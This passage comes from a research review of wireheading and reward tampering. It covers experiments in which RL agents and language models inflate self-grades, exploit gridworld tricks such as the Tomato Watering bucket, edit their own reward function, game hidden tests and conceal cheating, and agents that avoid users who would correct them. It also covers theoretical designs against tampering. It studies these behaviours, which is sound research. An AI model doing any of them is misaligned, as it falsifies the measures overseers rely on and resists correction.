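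The agents pressed the button on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the setting, so they did not learn to press it all the time. Chance alone would give 14%, and their choices stayed close to random. They often picked up the key but seldom opened the door. One likely reason is that the needs were already near zero, so the key and the door earned almost no extra reward. This can't be the whole explanation, because in one group of runs, agents with only the task reward solved the maze 11 times out of 20, while agents with the extra reward and the button solved it once out of 20.

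A small price on the button was enough to restore the task. Metoyer tested several prices in DoorKey at one setting:

| Price per press | Runs that solved the task | Median share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |
| No button | 20 of 20 | – |

On a simplified grid, the best policy stops using the button once the penalty for using it exceeds about 0.011. The button adds only about 0.012 to that policy's reward, because getting the key and opening the door relieve the needs anyway. Metoyer had predicted that PPO would keep tampering at a penalty of 0.1, but it solved the task in all 20 runs, though it learned more slowly than without the button and still pressed it at least once per episode in 7 runs.

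This is encouraging for the use of penalties, but the penalty had to outweigh only a small gain, much smaller than what an agent could get from a delusion box.

Metoyer also found a form of reward hacking. When the needs grew quickly, some agents without the button kept dropping the key and picking it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. At one growth rate, 18 of 20 DoorKey runs ended this way. At an even faster rate, the extra reward for agents that did this was negative in total, because their other needs stayed high. In KeyCorridor, agents did this early in training but later stopped. All these agents had learned habits that reward once reinforced, or no stable habits at all, and none successfully maximised reward, much as Turner's account would suggest.

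### Language models that mark their own work

Metoyer's agents had a sensible optimum available and missed it. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied a case where manipulating the reward is the optimum. They prove that it is the best choice under three conditions, with rewards between 0 and 1:

- The manipulating action always gives an expected reward of 1.
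- No honest action gives an expected reward above some limit r, which is less than 1.
- The manipulating action is always available.

An agent that always manipulates gets the maximum reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, this is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If r is 0.8, one honest action followed by manipulation is worth at most 0.8 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.8. The difference is at least 1 − r, here 0.2, for any discount factor. Ring and Orseau's agent had to consider whether its delusion box existed, but under these conditions the agent has no such uncertainty and loses no reward by tampering.

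Africa and Ting created these conditions by having a language model answer a question and then grade its own answer from 0 to 1. If the grade is the reward, the model can always get the maximum reward by giving itself a 1. They trained two models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, to do single-digit arithmetic, classify film reviews as positive or negative, and summarize news in one sentence. They used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, and trained for 500 rounds.

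The training had three versions. In the first, the models gave no grades, and an external measure of accuracy set the reward. In the second, they graded themselves, but the grades had no effect on the reward. In the third, their grades were the reward. The last two versions used the same prompts, so any difference between them came from the link between grade and reward.

On summaries, the Llama model that set its own reward soon graded itself at about 0.95, while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. The same model reached an accuracy of about 0.20 when the external measure set the reward. The average gap between grade and accuracy was about 0.92 on summaries, compared with 0.20 on film reviews.

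Only part of this gap came from the reward. When the grades had no effect, the gap on summaries was still about 0.55, so linking the grades to reward added roughly 0.37. The external measure, ROUGE, scores a summary by how many words it shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score badly. A model could seem overconfident partly because ROUGE scored its summaries too low. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the gap was close to zero or negative when the grades had no effect.

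The other model, Mistral, kept an accuracy of about 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Perhaps it could already do the arithmetic and training gave it no reason to stop. This seems more likely than Africa and Ting's suggestion that more capable models may treat the task and the manipulation as two sources of reward. In this version, the grade was the only source of reward, and accuracy added nothing to it.

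This case counts as tampering because the model falsified the measurement that set its reward. The designers had put that measurement under the model's control, so it didn't have to break into anything. The result doesn't show that either model pursued reward for its own sake. REINFORCE strengthens whatever behavior preceded a high reward, which here was writing a high grade. A model that did not represent the effect of its grades on its training would have learned the same behavior.

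### A bucket that makes every tomato look watered

The AI safety gridworlds are small grid games from 2017 that separate the reward an agent observes from a hidden score measuring how well it did what the designer wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted nine of them into text and tested four language models without further training. The prompts described the grid, the agent's symbol and the possible moves, but not the goal or the rewards.

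Only one of these games, Tomato Watering, tests tampering. The agent's task is to water tomato plants, but it can also step on a bucket that makes every plant look watered. The observed reward counts the plants that look watered, and the hidden score counts those that are. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4, and GPT-4.1-mini had 10.7 and 3.6. One of the two Qwen models had a smaller gap between reward and score, and the other had 5.0 on both.

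These gaps are weak evidence of a motive. The models weren't told that watered plants earned reward or that the bucket affected the reward, so a model might have stepped on the bucket while exploring. Even GPT-5-mini's observed reward was only about a quarter of the estimated maximum of 55, which would be odd for an agent that had found the trick and wanted reward. A good score can also be accidental. In another game, a Qwen model scored well for not resisting shutdown, but only because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item it should collect.

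Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on four of the games, including two that involve hacking. In Boat Race, an agent should complete laps but earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction. After training, the larger models moved back and forth over a single arrow, which gave an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score close to 0. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, earned an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of 25. Before training, the models had shown no such gaps between observed reward and hidden score.

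Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration. The models' prior knowledge let them find a rewarding strategy at once, and training entrenched it before they found a safer one. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this, and more precise credit for individual steps didn't prevent it. In Boat Race, though, the reward may be a large part of the problem. An untrained Qwen model that completed laps had an observed reward of 24, only slightly more than the 22 for moving back and forth. So small a difference gave the models little incentive to complete laps, however well they explored.

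### From small cheats to rewriting the reward

In the experiments above, either the researchers supplied an easy way to tamper or the task itself was flawed. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model trained on smaller forms of cheating would go on to tamper with its reward. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that became increasingly easy to game, then gave it a new task in which it could edit its own reward function, which it had never been trained to do.

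The model occasionally tampered with its reward. Turner reports 8 edits in 33,000 trials, or about one in 4,000. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also puts the rate at well below 1%, and says that neither retraining the model not to game its tasks nor training it to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

This is reward tampering in the strict sense, but people interpret it differently. Turner emphasises that the model almost never edited a function it could easily have changed, as he had predicted. The review calls it striking that the model did this at all. Both readings fit a rate of one in 4,000, which is too low for an agent that reliably prefers reward to its task but would still mean about 240 edits in a million attempts. The review's main reservation is that the researchers had arranged the training tasks in an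 artificial order, so the result shows that such a progression can happen, but not how often it would in normal training.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a setting closer to normal training, using the kind of reinforcement learning environments that the company uses in production. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite this study as evidence that training on open reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on very different prompts. They suggest that a model trained this way comes to treat the grader's approval as a separate target from doing the task well. Developers can reduce the spread of misaligned behaviour by changing the prompt during training so that the rewarded behaviour no longer conflicts with the instructions, but this doesn't always prevent it.

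### Cheating by frontier models

Large commercial models now cheat often enough that outside evaluators measure how often they do. METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI systems, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model designed some of its submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task and tried to hide this.

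These cases look like hacking as defined here, because the models obtained information about the scoring but left the scorer intact. Even "hacking" is a loose description of them. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that under one common definition, nobody can identify reward hacking from a model's behaviour alone, because it means behaviour that the training reward favoured. An evaluation score may never be used in training, so a model that cheats in an evaluation may be carrying over a habit from training, or mistaking the evaluation for training.

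Some cases are also hard to classify as hacking or tampering. A reader of Turner's later essay mentions a model that was asked to make a program run faster and instead changed the timer to report zero. Another reader would treat the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera. By Everitt and colleagues' account, this is still tampering, because falsifying the inputs corrupts the reward as effectively as rewriting the function. Turner's statement that observed cases are "basically pure specification gaming" therefore seems a little too strong.

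Some of his readers think the distinction matters less than he suggests. One describes current models as trying to do whatever would score well if nobody tampered with the reward function. Such a model would exploit a badly written test but not alter the stored reward. It could cause much of the same harm as a true reward optimiser, and protecting the reward hardware would not stop it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

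A model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers as long as the grader and developers prefer the same thing. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore trained models to believe that these preferences differ. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts which stated, for example, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. They trained another copy on documents that stated the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

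They taught models the grader's preference through training instead of stating it in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. They also had to include another party whose preference conflicted with the grader's. In early trials with only one party, models inferred that if the grader liked a style, users and developers probably liked it too.

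To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please, but it was less reliable elsewhere. On three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly, perhaps because the original model already did and the extra training was too weak to reverse this.

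They then applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, though the growth was uncertain on some tasks. The results changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership.

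In a more serious test, the model first promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and was then given a coding task that it could complete only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise, depending on what it had learned from the documents.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
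|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from any of these documents, so believing that dishonesty was rewarded did not make it more dishonest. It became mostly honest when it believed that honesty was rewarded, even though it also believed that the leadership wanted the task finished. In a second test, on falsifying reports, the late model was again much more sensitive to the grader than the early one.

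This comes closer to Turner's definition of a reward optimiser than any of the experiments above. In the last column, the late model usually gave up the task to do what it believed the grader would reward. Reading so much about honesty could make any model more honest, which may account for part of the effect. Højmark and colleagues think this explains why both sets of documents made the early model break its promise less often. But it can't easily explain the large difference between the two columns for the late model, because both sets discussed honesty.

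Training on hacking had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Hacking can therefore come with a much broader tendency to follow the grader, but the size of the effect varies widely between models.

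A model can also track its grader without mentioning it. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs that the model was taking a grader into account in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This suggests that the representation helped the model earn reward.

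The o3 models did not tamper with anything in these tests. They adjusted their behaviour to what they believed a working grader would reward, so the results don't show that they would overwrite the reward if they could. Højmark and colleagues also can't tell whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further changes to its weights. Both kinds of model would follow the grader during training, but a model protecting another goal would have no reason to continue once the grader could no longer affect it.

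## Can an agent be given a goal about the world instead of a reward?

Penalties and supervision can make tampering less attractive to an agent, but they leave it pursuing reward. Several researchers have tried to remove the motive for tampering instead. Their approach is to have the agent judge possible futures by a standard it can't meet by changing its own inputs. A chess agent of this kind would get a utility of 1 for a won position on the board and −1 for a lost one, whatever its sensors reported. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world. A reward-maximising agent would enter the machine, while an agent with a utility function over states of the world would stay out.

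### From rewards to histories

Daniel Dewey took an early step towards this in 2011, when he considered replacing the reward with a utility function that scores the agent's entire history of actions and observations. This approach is called observation-utility maximisation.

It helps to score the agent's actions as well as what it sees. A history in which the agent programs its delusion box and then sees a bridge differs from one in which it builds the bridge, and a designer can give the first a score of 0. Everitt and colleagues point out that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a suitable function always exists, because the function can give points only while the agent follows that policy. In one of their small grid games, the agent should push a diamond into a goal area but can also stick pictures of diamonds on its camera. A function that gives points only for moving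 one step up, moving one step right and then standing still would prevent the deception. But a designer who already knows the right moves could program them directly.

A more useful function would have to recognise success and tampering in histories the designer never imagined. Mennen (2012) objects in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* that such a function would still depend only on what the agent sees and does, so the agent would exploit any flaw in the rules against deception.

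Dewey's main proposal was that the agent should learn its utility function. The agent starts with a pool of candidate functions U and a rule that gives each one a probability based on the history h. It then values an action a as follows:

V(a) = Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h), with the sums over possible future histories and candidate functions

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that can take a sandwich to its owner's home or workplace. Suppose the drone thinks there is a 60% chance that the owner wants it at home. A correct delivery is worth 1 at home and 0.8 at work, where the sandwich arrives cold. If the drone asks first, it can expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. But if its rule accepts any message in the owner's name as proof, the drone can send itself a request for home delivery and expect 1. It therefore has a reason to corrupt the evidence about its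 goal, even though it has no reward signal.

### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent first finds the program q that best explains its history, then uses that program to estimate the hidden states z of the world and scores those:

q = the program with the largest P(h | q) × 2^(−ℓ(q))

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × U(h, z), with the sum over possible sequences of hidden states

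The first step balances accuracy against simplicity. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin gives them a probability of 0.125, so it would score higher if it were even one bit shorter.

One of Hibbard's examples works like a betting game. A hidden switch is either on or off, and every fourth step a coin toss sets it again. At each step, the agent bets on the switch's next setting. It can watch the switch, or it can use a delusion box to make its sensor show any setting it likes. If it watches, it wins three of every four bets for certain and the fourth half the time, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. What the box is worth depends on how the agent scores its bets:

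| A bet wins if it matches | Average utility when watching | Average utility when always using the box |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees next | 0.875 | 1 |
| The switch in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

An agent that scores its bets by what it sees can make the box display whatever it has just bet. Hibbard's agent knows from its model that the box doesn't affect the switch. If it always used the box, it would have to guess the switch's state, so it keeps watching the switch.

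However, this agent avoids the box only because it needs information. It could look once after each coin toss, then use the box for the next three steps without losing anything, because it would already know the setting. Hibbard acknowledges the general problem that, in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe and so has no reason to prefer true observations to false ones. This is less worrying than a reward-maximiser's use of the box, since the agent would still be pursuing its goal.

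In Hibbard's other example, the agent's utility depends on something it never observes directly. Three switches cycle through seven configurations, with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The agent sees two of the switches and has to match the third, which it can infer from them. If it uses the delusion box and stops observing the switches, the chance that the cycle has slipped at least once reaches 50% after about 69 steps. Hibbard proves that this agent also doesn't use the box, but he has only these two examples and no theorem for a broad class of agents.

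Mennen's version uses every program that fits the history instead of only the best one. Each program, together with the agent's actions, determines everything that happens in a possible world, so the utility function can score that world directly. The agent weights each score by the program's prior probability. If the agent fakes pictures of a bridge, the programs that fit its history still simulate a world without a bridge, so the score is 0.

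### AIXI without rewards

Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's discounted sum of rewards with a utility function over histories, so the environment no longer has to send rewards. They allow any non-negative function that meets their continuity condition, which guarantees that a best plan exists. Mennen had already imposed a similar condition. Hibbard's proposal fits this framework because he computes a utility between 0 and 1 from the history at each step and discounts later steps so that the weights have a finite sum.

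The designer must also decide how to treat the missing probability in AIXI's predictions. If it represents ignorance rather than death, one option Wyeth and Hutter consider is to assume the worst possible continuation. Suppose two percepts have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and lead to utilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The missing probability is 0.1, and the worst continuation has a utility of 0.2. The expected utility is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.71. If rewards can be 0 but never negative, this rule gives AIXI's usual value, because the worst continuation is to receive no more reward. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify such pessimism.

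Their framework does not by itself prevent tampering. It allows the utility function to be a discounted sum of received rewards, and an agent with that function would still use a delusion box.

### Whose utility function judges the future?

A goal about the world does not help if the agent would replace it with an easier one. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) explains that he isn't addicted to methamphetamine because he expects the drug would stop him from valuing his health and his wife, and he judges that future by his current values.

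The three agents that Heinisch confronted with the Simpleton Gambit differ in which function they use to judge the future. Suppose an agent's present utility function gives 0.6 for each step of work. The agent can spend the next step, which then counts for 0, replacing that function with one that gives 1 for everything. The table shows what the agent expects from each choice:

| The agent judges the future by | 10 steps left: keep / replace | 2 steps left: keep / replace |
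|---|---|---|
| Today's function | 6 / 5.4 | 1.2 / 0.6 |
| The function it has at each moment | 6 / 9 | 1.2 / 1 |
| The function it has at the end | 6 / 10 | 1.2 / 2 |

The agent that uses its final function tampers in both cases, since the new function also assigns maximum utility to the past. The agent that uses each moment's function tampers when it has at least three steps left to benefit from the result. Heinisch at first proposed this agent after finding fault with the other two, but she conceded to a commenter that it would probably accept the Simpleton Gambit.

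The agent that uses today's function refuses, but it wrongly expects to keep working for 0.6 per step after the replacement. Heinisch calls it inconsistent because it prepares for opportunities that it will predictably not take. For example, if its designers planned to switch it from building bridges to painting houses tomorrow, it might spend today buying steel for bridges.

Another commenter doubted that any formula could help, since a machine has to compute its goal somewhere and can always change the result. But a machine that judges possible futures by its current goal function usually has no reason to do so.

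### Incentives as paths in a diagram

Everitt and colleagues make this argument precise with causal influence diagrams. A square represents a decision by the agent, a diamond something the agent tries to maximise, and a circle anything else that may vary. Solid arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides.

An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its diamonds. For an agent that maximises received reward, two such paths matter most:

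- **Doing the task:** action → state of the world → reward
- **Tampering:** action → reward function → reward

The incentive can exist only if there is a path, but it may be absent even then. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state gains nothing by changing it.

The agent can remove the tampering path by scoring every future state with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine. At step k, the agent replaces the sum of R(state t, function t) with the sum of R(state t, function k). Its actions can't change function k, which was already fixed when it chose them. How the agent treats later functions depends on whether it expects them to affect its own behaviour.

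Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with another grid game, which contains one diamond and two rocks. The designer wants the diamond in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user stands on the agent's direct route and corrects the function if the agent passes. The agent can also walk round the user, or step on controls that change what rocks and diamonds are worth.

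| Agent | What happens to the reward function | What the agent collects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it receives | The agent makes rocks and diamonds both pay | Rocks and the diamond |
| Uses its current function and plans for changes | The agent avoids the user and the controls | Rocks |
| Uses its current function and ignores changes | The user corrects it | The diamond |

The agent that plans for changes predicts that a corrected reward function would make it collect diamonds later, which is bad according to its current function. The diagram shows this as the longer path action → next reward function → next action → state → reward by the current function. The agent therefore protects its current function, including any mistakes in it, as the realistic agent from the work on self-modification does.

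The agent that ignores changes chooses each action as if its current function would also control all its later actions. It therefore doesn't consider the longer path, and has no reason to avoid the user or visit the controls. It sets out to collect rocks, meets the user on the way and switches to the diamond. This is Heinisch's inconsistent agent, and here its false expectation is useful because it lets people correct the agent.

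As a side effect, the agent doesn't protect its function from accidents or attackers either. If the controls lay on its direct route, it would walk over them just as readily. It may also waste effort moving rocks into the goal area that it later has to move out. Everitt and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether protecting the function matters more than being able to correct it.

The training method may affect whether an agent ignores changes or plans for them. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which values an action by assuming the best action will follow, may naturally ignore changes. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may naturally plan for them.

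These results depend on assumptions that can fail. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, the agent may want to change it to show that it will cooperate, much as Miller and colleagues' AI might change its goals to deter muggers. Another assumption is that the agent can't learn about the world from changes to its function. If it can, an agent that plans for such changes might alter the function just to see how the user reacts.

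### Learning the goal without choosing it

An agent with a fixed utility function has nothing to learn about its goal, while the sandwich drone could choose what it learned. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) looks for conditions under which an agent that is still learning its values has no reason to manipulate the process. Everitt and Hutter adapt his principle that an agent's actions should not shift its expected beliefs about what is good.

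In value reinforcement learning, a person sees the true state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. The agent treats this reward as evidence about the person's utility function. It keeps separate beliefs about the reward it would receive in each state and what that state is really worth. The two agree as long as the reward sensor works.

Suppose a chess agent thinks there is an 80% chance that checkmate is worth 1 and a 20% chance that it is worth 0. It could instead rewire its sensor to report 1 and leave the game unfinished, but it thinks there is only a 10% chance that the resulting state is worth 1.

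| Action | Chance of receiving 1 | Chance that the state is worth 1 | Value without a constraint | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate | 80% | 80% | 0.8 | Yes |
| Rewire the sensor | 100% | 10% | 1 | No |

Without a constraint, the agent expects to receive a 1 after rewiring and to take it as proof that the person likes rewired sensors. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent values actions exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser does. They therefore permit only actions for which the two sets of beliefs agree in every state that might result. The received reward then drops out of the value formula:

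V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × P(u) × u(s), with the sum over possible states s and utility functions u

The agent can still learn, because a reward of 1 after checkmate would settle what checkmate is worth. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change how likely you think it is that there is milk, but seeing the milk should. The designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering, since the agent can check the constraint using its own beliefs.

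The constraint allows some faults. If the agent thinks checkmate is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, wiring that swaps the two rewards satisfies the constraint, because each reward still has a probability of one half. The agent gains nothing by swapping them, but if it did, it would learn the opposite of the truth. Everitt and Hutter assume that the sensor works unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. Their theorem covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and they leave open how to build beliefs about utility that reliably match the agent's beliefs about reward.

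Everitt and colleagues describe two related designs. In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise a fixed but hidden reward function and treats everything the user tells it as evidence about it. The agent can't change the hidden function, so its only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. In the grid game, it goes straight to the user. In a more complex world, it might interrogate the user by force. The designer also has to specify how the user's statements relate to the hidden function, and a mistake in that specification could lead the agent to dismiss a valid correction.

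In the other design, the agent predicts which reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent can then learn from experience how users give feedback, but it might ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined situation. As a safeguard for both designs, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent should ignore possible changes to its learning process when it plans, so that it would have no reason to stop the user from switching that process off.

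### Can the agent tell real success from apparent success?

Another of Heinisch's commenters raised the more basic objection that an agent can judge whether it has succeeded only from its sensory data, however a designer defines the goal. The agent infers its model of the world from its history, so the model is no better than that history.

A goal about the world can remove an agent's reason to deceive itself, but it can't protect the agent from honest mistakes. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge is finished, then programs its delusion box to show pictures of a finished bridge. It knows that the pictures would appear whether or not the bridge was finished, so they are no evidence and the probability stays at 1%. If somebody else had installed the false pictures without the agent's knowledge, it might be completely fooled.

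Some tasks may also give the agent too little evidence of its progress. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent's beliefs can't contain more information than its history, so in an uncertain world its observations must sometimes show whether it has made progress. A designer can encourage the agent to look for this evidence by giving it credit only when success is clear.

A capable agent might still find states of the world to which its utility function assigns the wrong value. The same commenter warned that a superintelligent agent would be working to widen the gap between the designer's best efforts and the best possible ones. Everitt and colleagues accept that an agent could exploit errors in how a reward function interprets its beliefs. They regard this as more manageable than a delusion box, because the beliefs of an agent with no reason to tamper with its model keep a stable relationship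 to the truth, which a designer could in principle learn to interpret.

### Can anyone write the goal down?

Even if the agent's beliefs are accurate, someone has to specify what it should value. Soares warns in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine will act as programmed, and that its program may poorly match what people intend. Hibbard assumes that designers can describe familiar things such as "John Smith" and "healthy", and that the agent will find matching parts in the model it learns. Each description in his examples matches exactly one variable, but in a real model it might match none or several. Hibbard leaves the matching algorithm to other researchers. With the learning agents, designers don't have to write the goal in full, but they still have to choose the candidate functions and their starting probabilities.

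The goal can also lose its meaning when the agent updates its model. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which a model represents 90% confidence in state 1 and 10% in state 2 as (0.9, 0.1). After retraining, it might represent the same beliefs as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward is the first number, the agent's reward for the same beliefs falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and it now has a reason to aim for state 2 instead of state 1.

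An agent that plans for changes to its model may try to preserve the old one, including its errors. Hibbard gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair. An agent that ignores such changes will accept a better model, but its reward function may then interpret its beliefs incorrectly. Updating the reward function along with the model would keep the goal the same, but only if someone can translate the old beliefs into the new ones. Everitt and colleagues leave it to future experiments to determine whether training can make an agent's beliefs transparent.

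## Can an agent learn the task from a reward that may be corrupted?

If nobody can write the goal down, the agent has to learn it from feedback, which may be wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) ask when an agent can still learn what its designer wants. They treat software bugs, broken sensors and tampering as one problem, because in each case the agent observes a reward that differs from the true one.

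### A robot with a broken sensor

A corrupt-reward decision process consists of states, actions and rules for how actions lead from one state to another. Each state s also has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C_s that turns it into the reward the agent observes:

observed reward in s = C_s(R(s))

In a healthy state, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. The agent sees only the observed reward, but the designer judges it by the true reward. Its regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the whole process would get.

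Suppose a cleaning robot can work in any of three rooms, and water in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor.

| Room | True reward per step | Observed reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hall | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shower | 0 | 1 |

A robot that maximises observed reward stands in the shower forever, with a regret of 0.9 per step. The sensor reads 1 every time the robot checks it in the shower, so averaging many readings doesn't correct the error, as it could if the error were random noise.

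### Why no agent can solve the general problem

In a hypothetical mirror-image house, each true reward is 1 minus the original. The kitchen is worth 0.1, the hall 0.7 and the shower 1. The sensors turn 0.1 into 0.9 and 0.7 into 0.3, and they report the shower correctly. The robot observes the same rewards in both houses, so it behaves the same way in both.

Whatever the robot does, its true rewards per step in the two houses add up to 1. The best room is worth 0.9 in one house and 1 in the other, so the robot's regrets add up to 1.9 − 1 = 0.9, and in at least one house its regret is 0.45 or more. A robot that tosses a coin between the kitchen and the shower has a regret of exactly 0.45 in both houses, which is the lowest worst-case regret any robot can achieve, however intelligent it is.

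If any corruption is possible, every process has a mirror image of this kind. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove a "no free lunch" theorem: without assumptions about the corruption, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

Everitt and colleagues then make the problem easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. They prove that a Bayesian agent can still do as badly as one that simply maximises observed reward, even though the Bayesian agent treats observed reward as evidence about the true reward and avoids states it believes are corrupt.

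Suppose a house has ten rooms with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the robot knows that at most two sensors are faulty. Its prior makes it distrust a perfect score, so it settles in the room that shows 0.9. But that room may really be worth 0.1, and the room that shows 0.1 may really be worth 1. Only two sensors would then be wrong, but the robot would stay in the worst room, with a regret of 0.9. With 100 rooms, the regret can reach 0.99. A different prior would usually lead the robot to a different room, whose sensor could be faulty in the same way.

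This result is about the worst case. If the designer knows how often each sensor fails and builds those rates into the prior, the Bayesian agent still does as well as possible on average. But the agent can't learn the rates from the rewards alone.

### Checking one room from another

The robot struggles because it can learn about the shower's reward only while it is in the shower. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can also learn about a state's reward while in other states. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

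Suppose the robot gets a report on every room from every room, and knows that at most one room gives false reports:

| Where the robot is | Report on kitchen | Report on hall | Report on shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Hall | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |

If the shower were really worth 1, the reports from both the kitchen and the hall would have to be false, which the robot knows is impossible. So the sensor in the shower must be faulty. With ordinary rewards, the robot would see only the diagonal of this table (0.9, 0.3 and 1) and would have nothing to compare those values with.

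If up to q states can give false reports, the agent needs reports on each state from more than 2q states, so that most of the reports are correct. One report is enough if it comes from a state that the designer has made safe, such as the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues prove that under either condition the agent learns all the true rewards in a finite expected time, and that its average regret then goes to zero.

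Whether real feedback meets these conditions depends on its source. An agent can receive a person's evaluations in the laboratory, and wherever it is, it can learn about any situation from stories about good and bad behaviour. Watching what a person does is less reliable, because it mostly reveals the value of nearby states. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which a corrupt state makes the agent misread the person's actions, and no other state provides evidence against the mistake.

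A majority vote also fails if the reports share an error. If everyone in the house wrongly believes that the shower is the best place for a robot, people in every room will report the same thing. The theory assumes that the corruption functions never change, and Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent can alter them, as it could with a delusion box.

### Choosing at random among good options

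An agent that can't cross-check its rewards can still avoid relying on the highest one. A quantilising agent, an idea from Jessica Taylor, explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ and stays there. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. An agent that searched for the most extreme apple might pick the rotten one every time.

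To derive a bound on the regret, suppose that there are N states, that at most q of them are corrupt, and that for any δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a reward of δ or more.

1. At least (1 − δ)N states pass the threshold.
2. In the worst case, all q corrupt states pass it too and have a true reward of 0. The agent picks one of them with a probability of at most q/((1 − δ)N).
3. Otherwise, its true reward is at least δ. Its expected true reward is therefore at least δ × [1 − q/((1 − δ)N)].
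4. No agent can get more than 1 per step, so the regret is at most 1 minus this amount.

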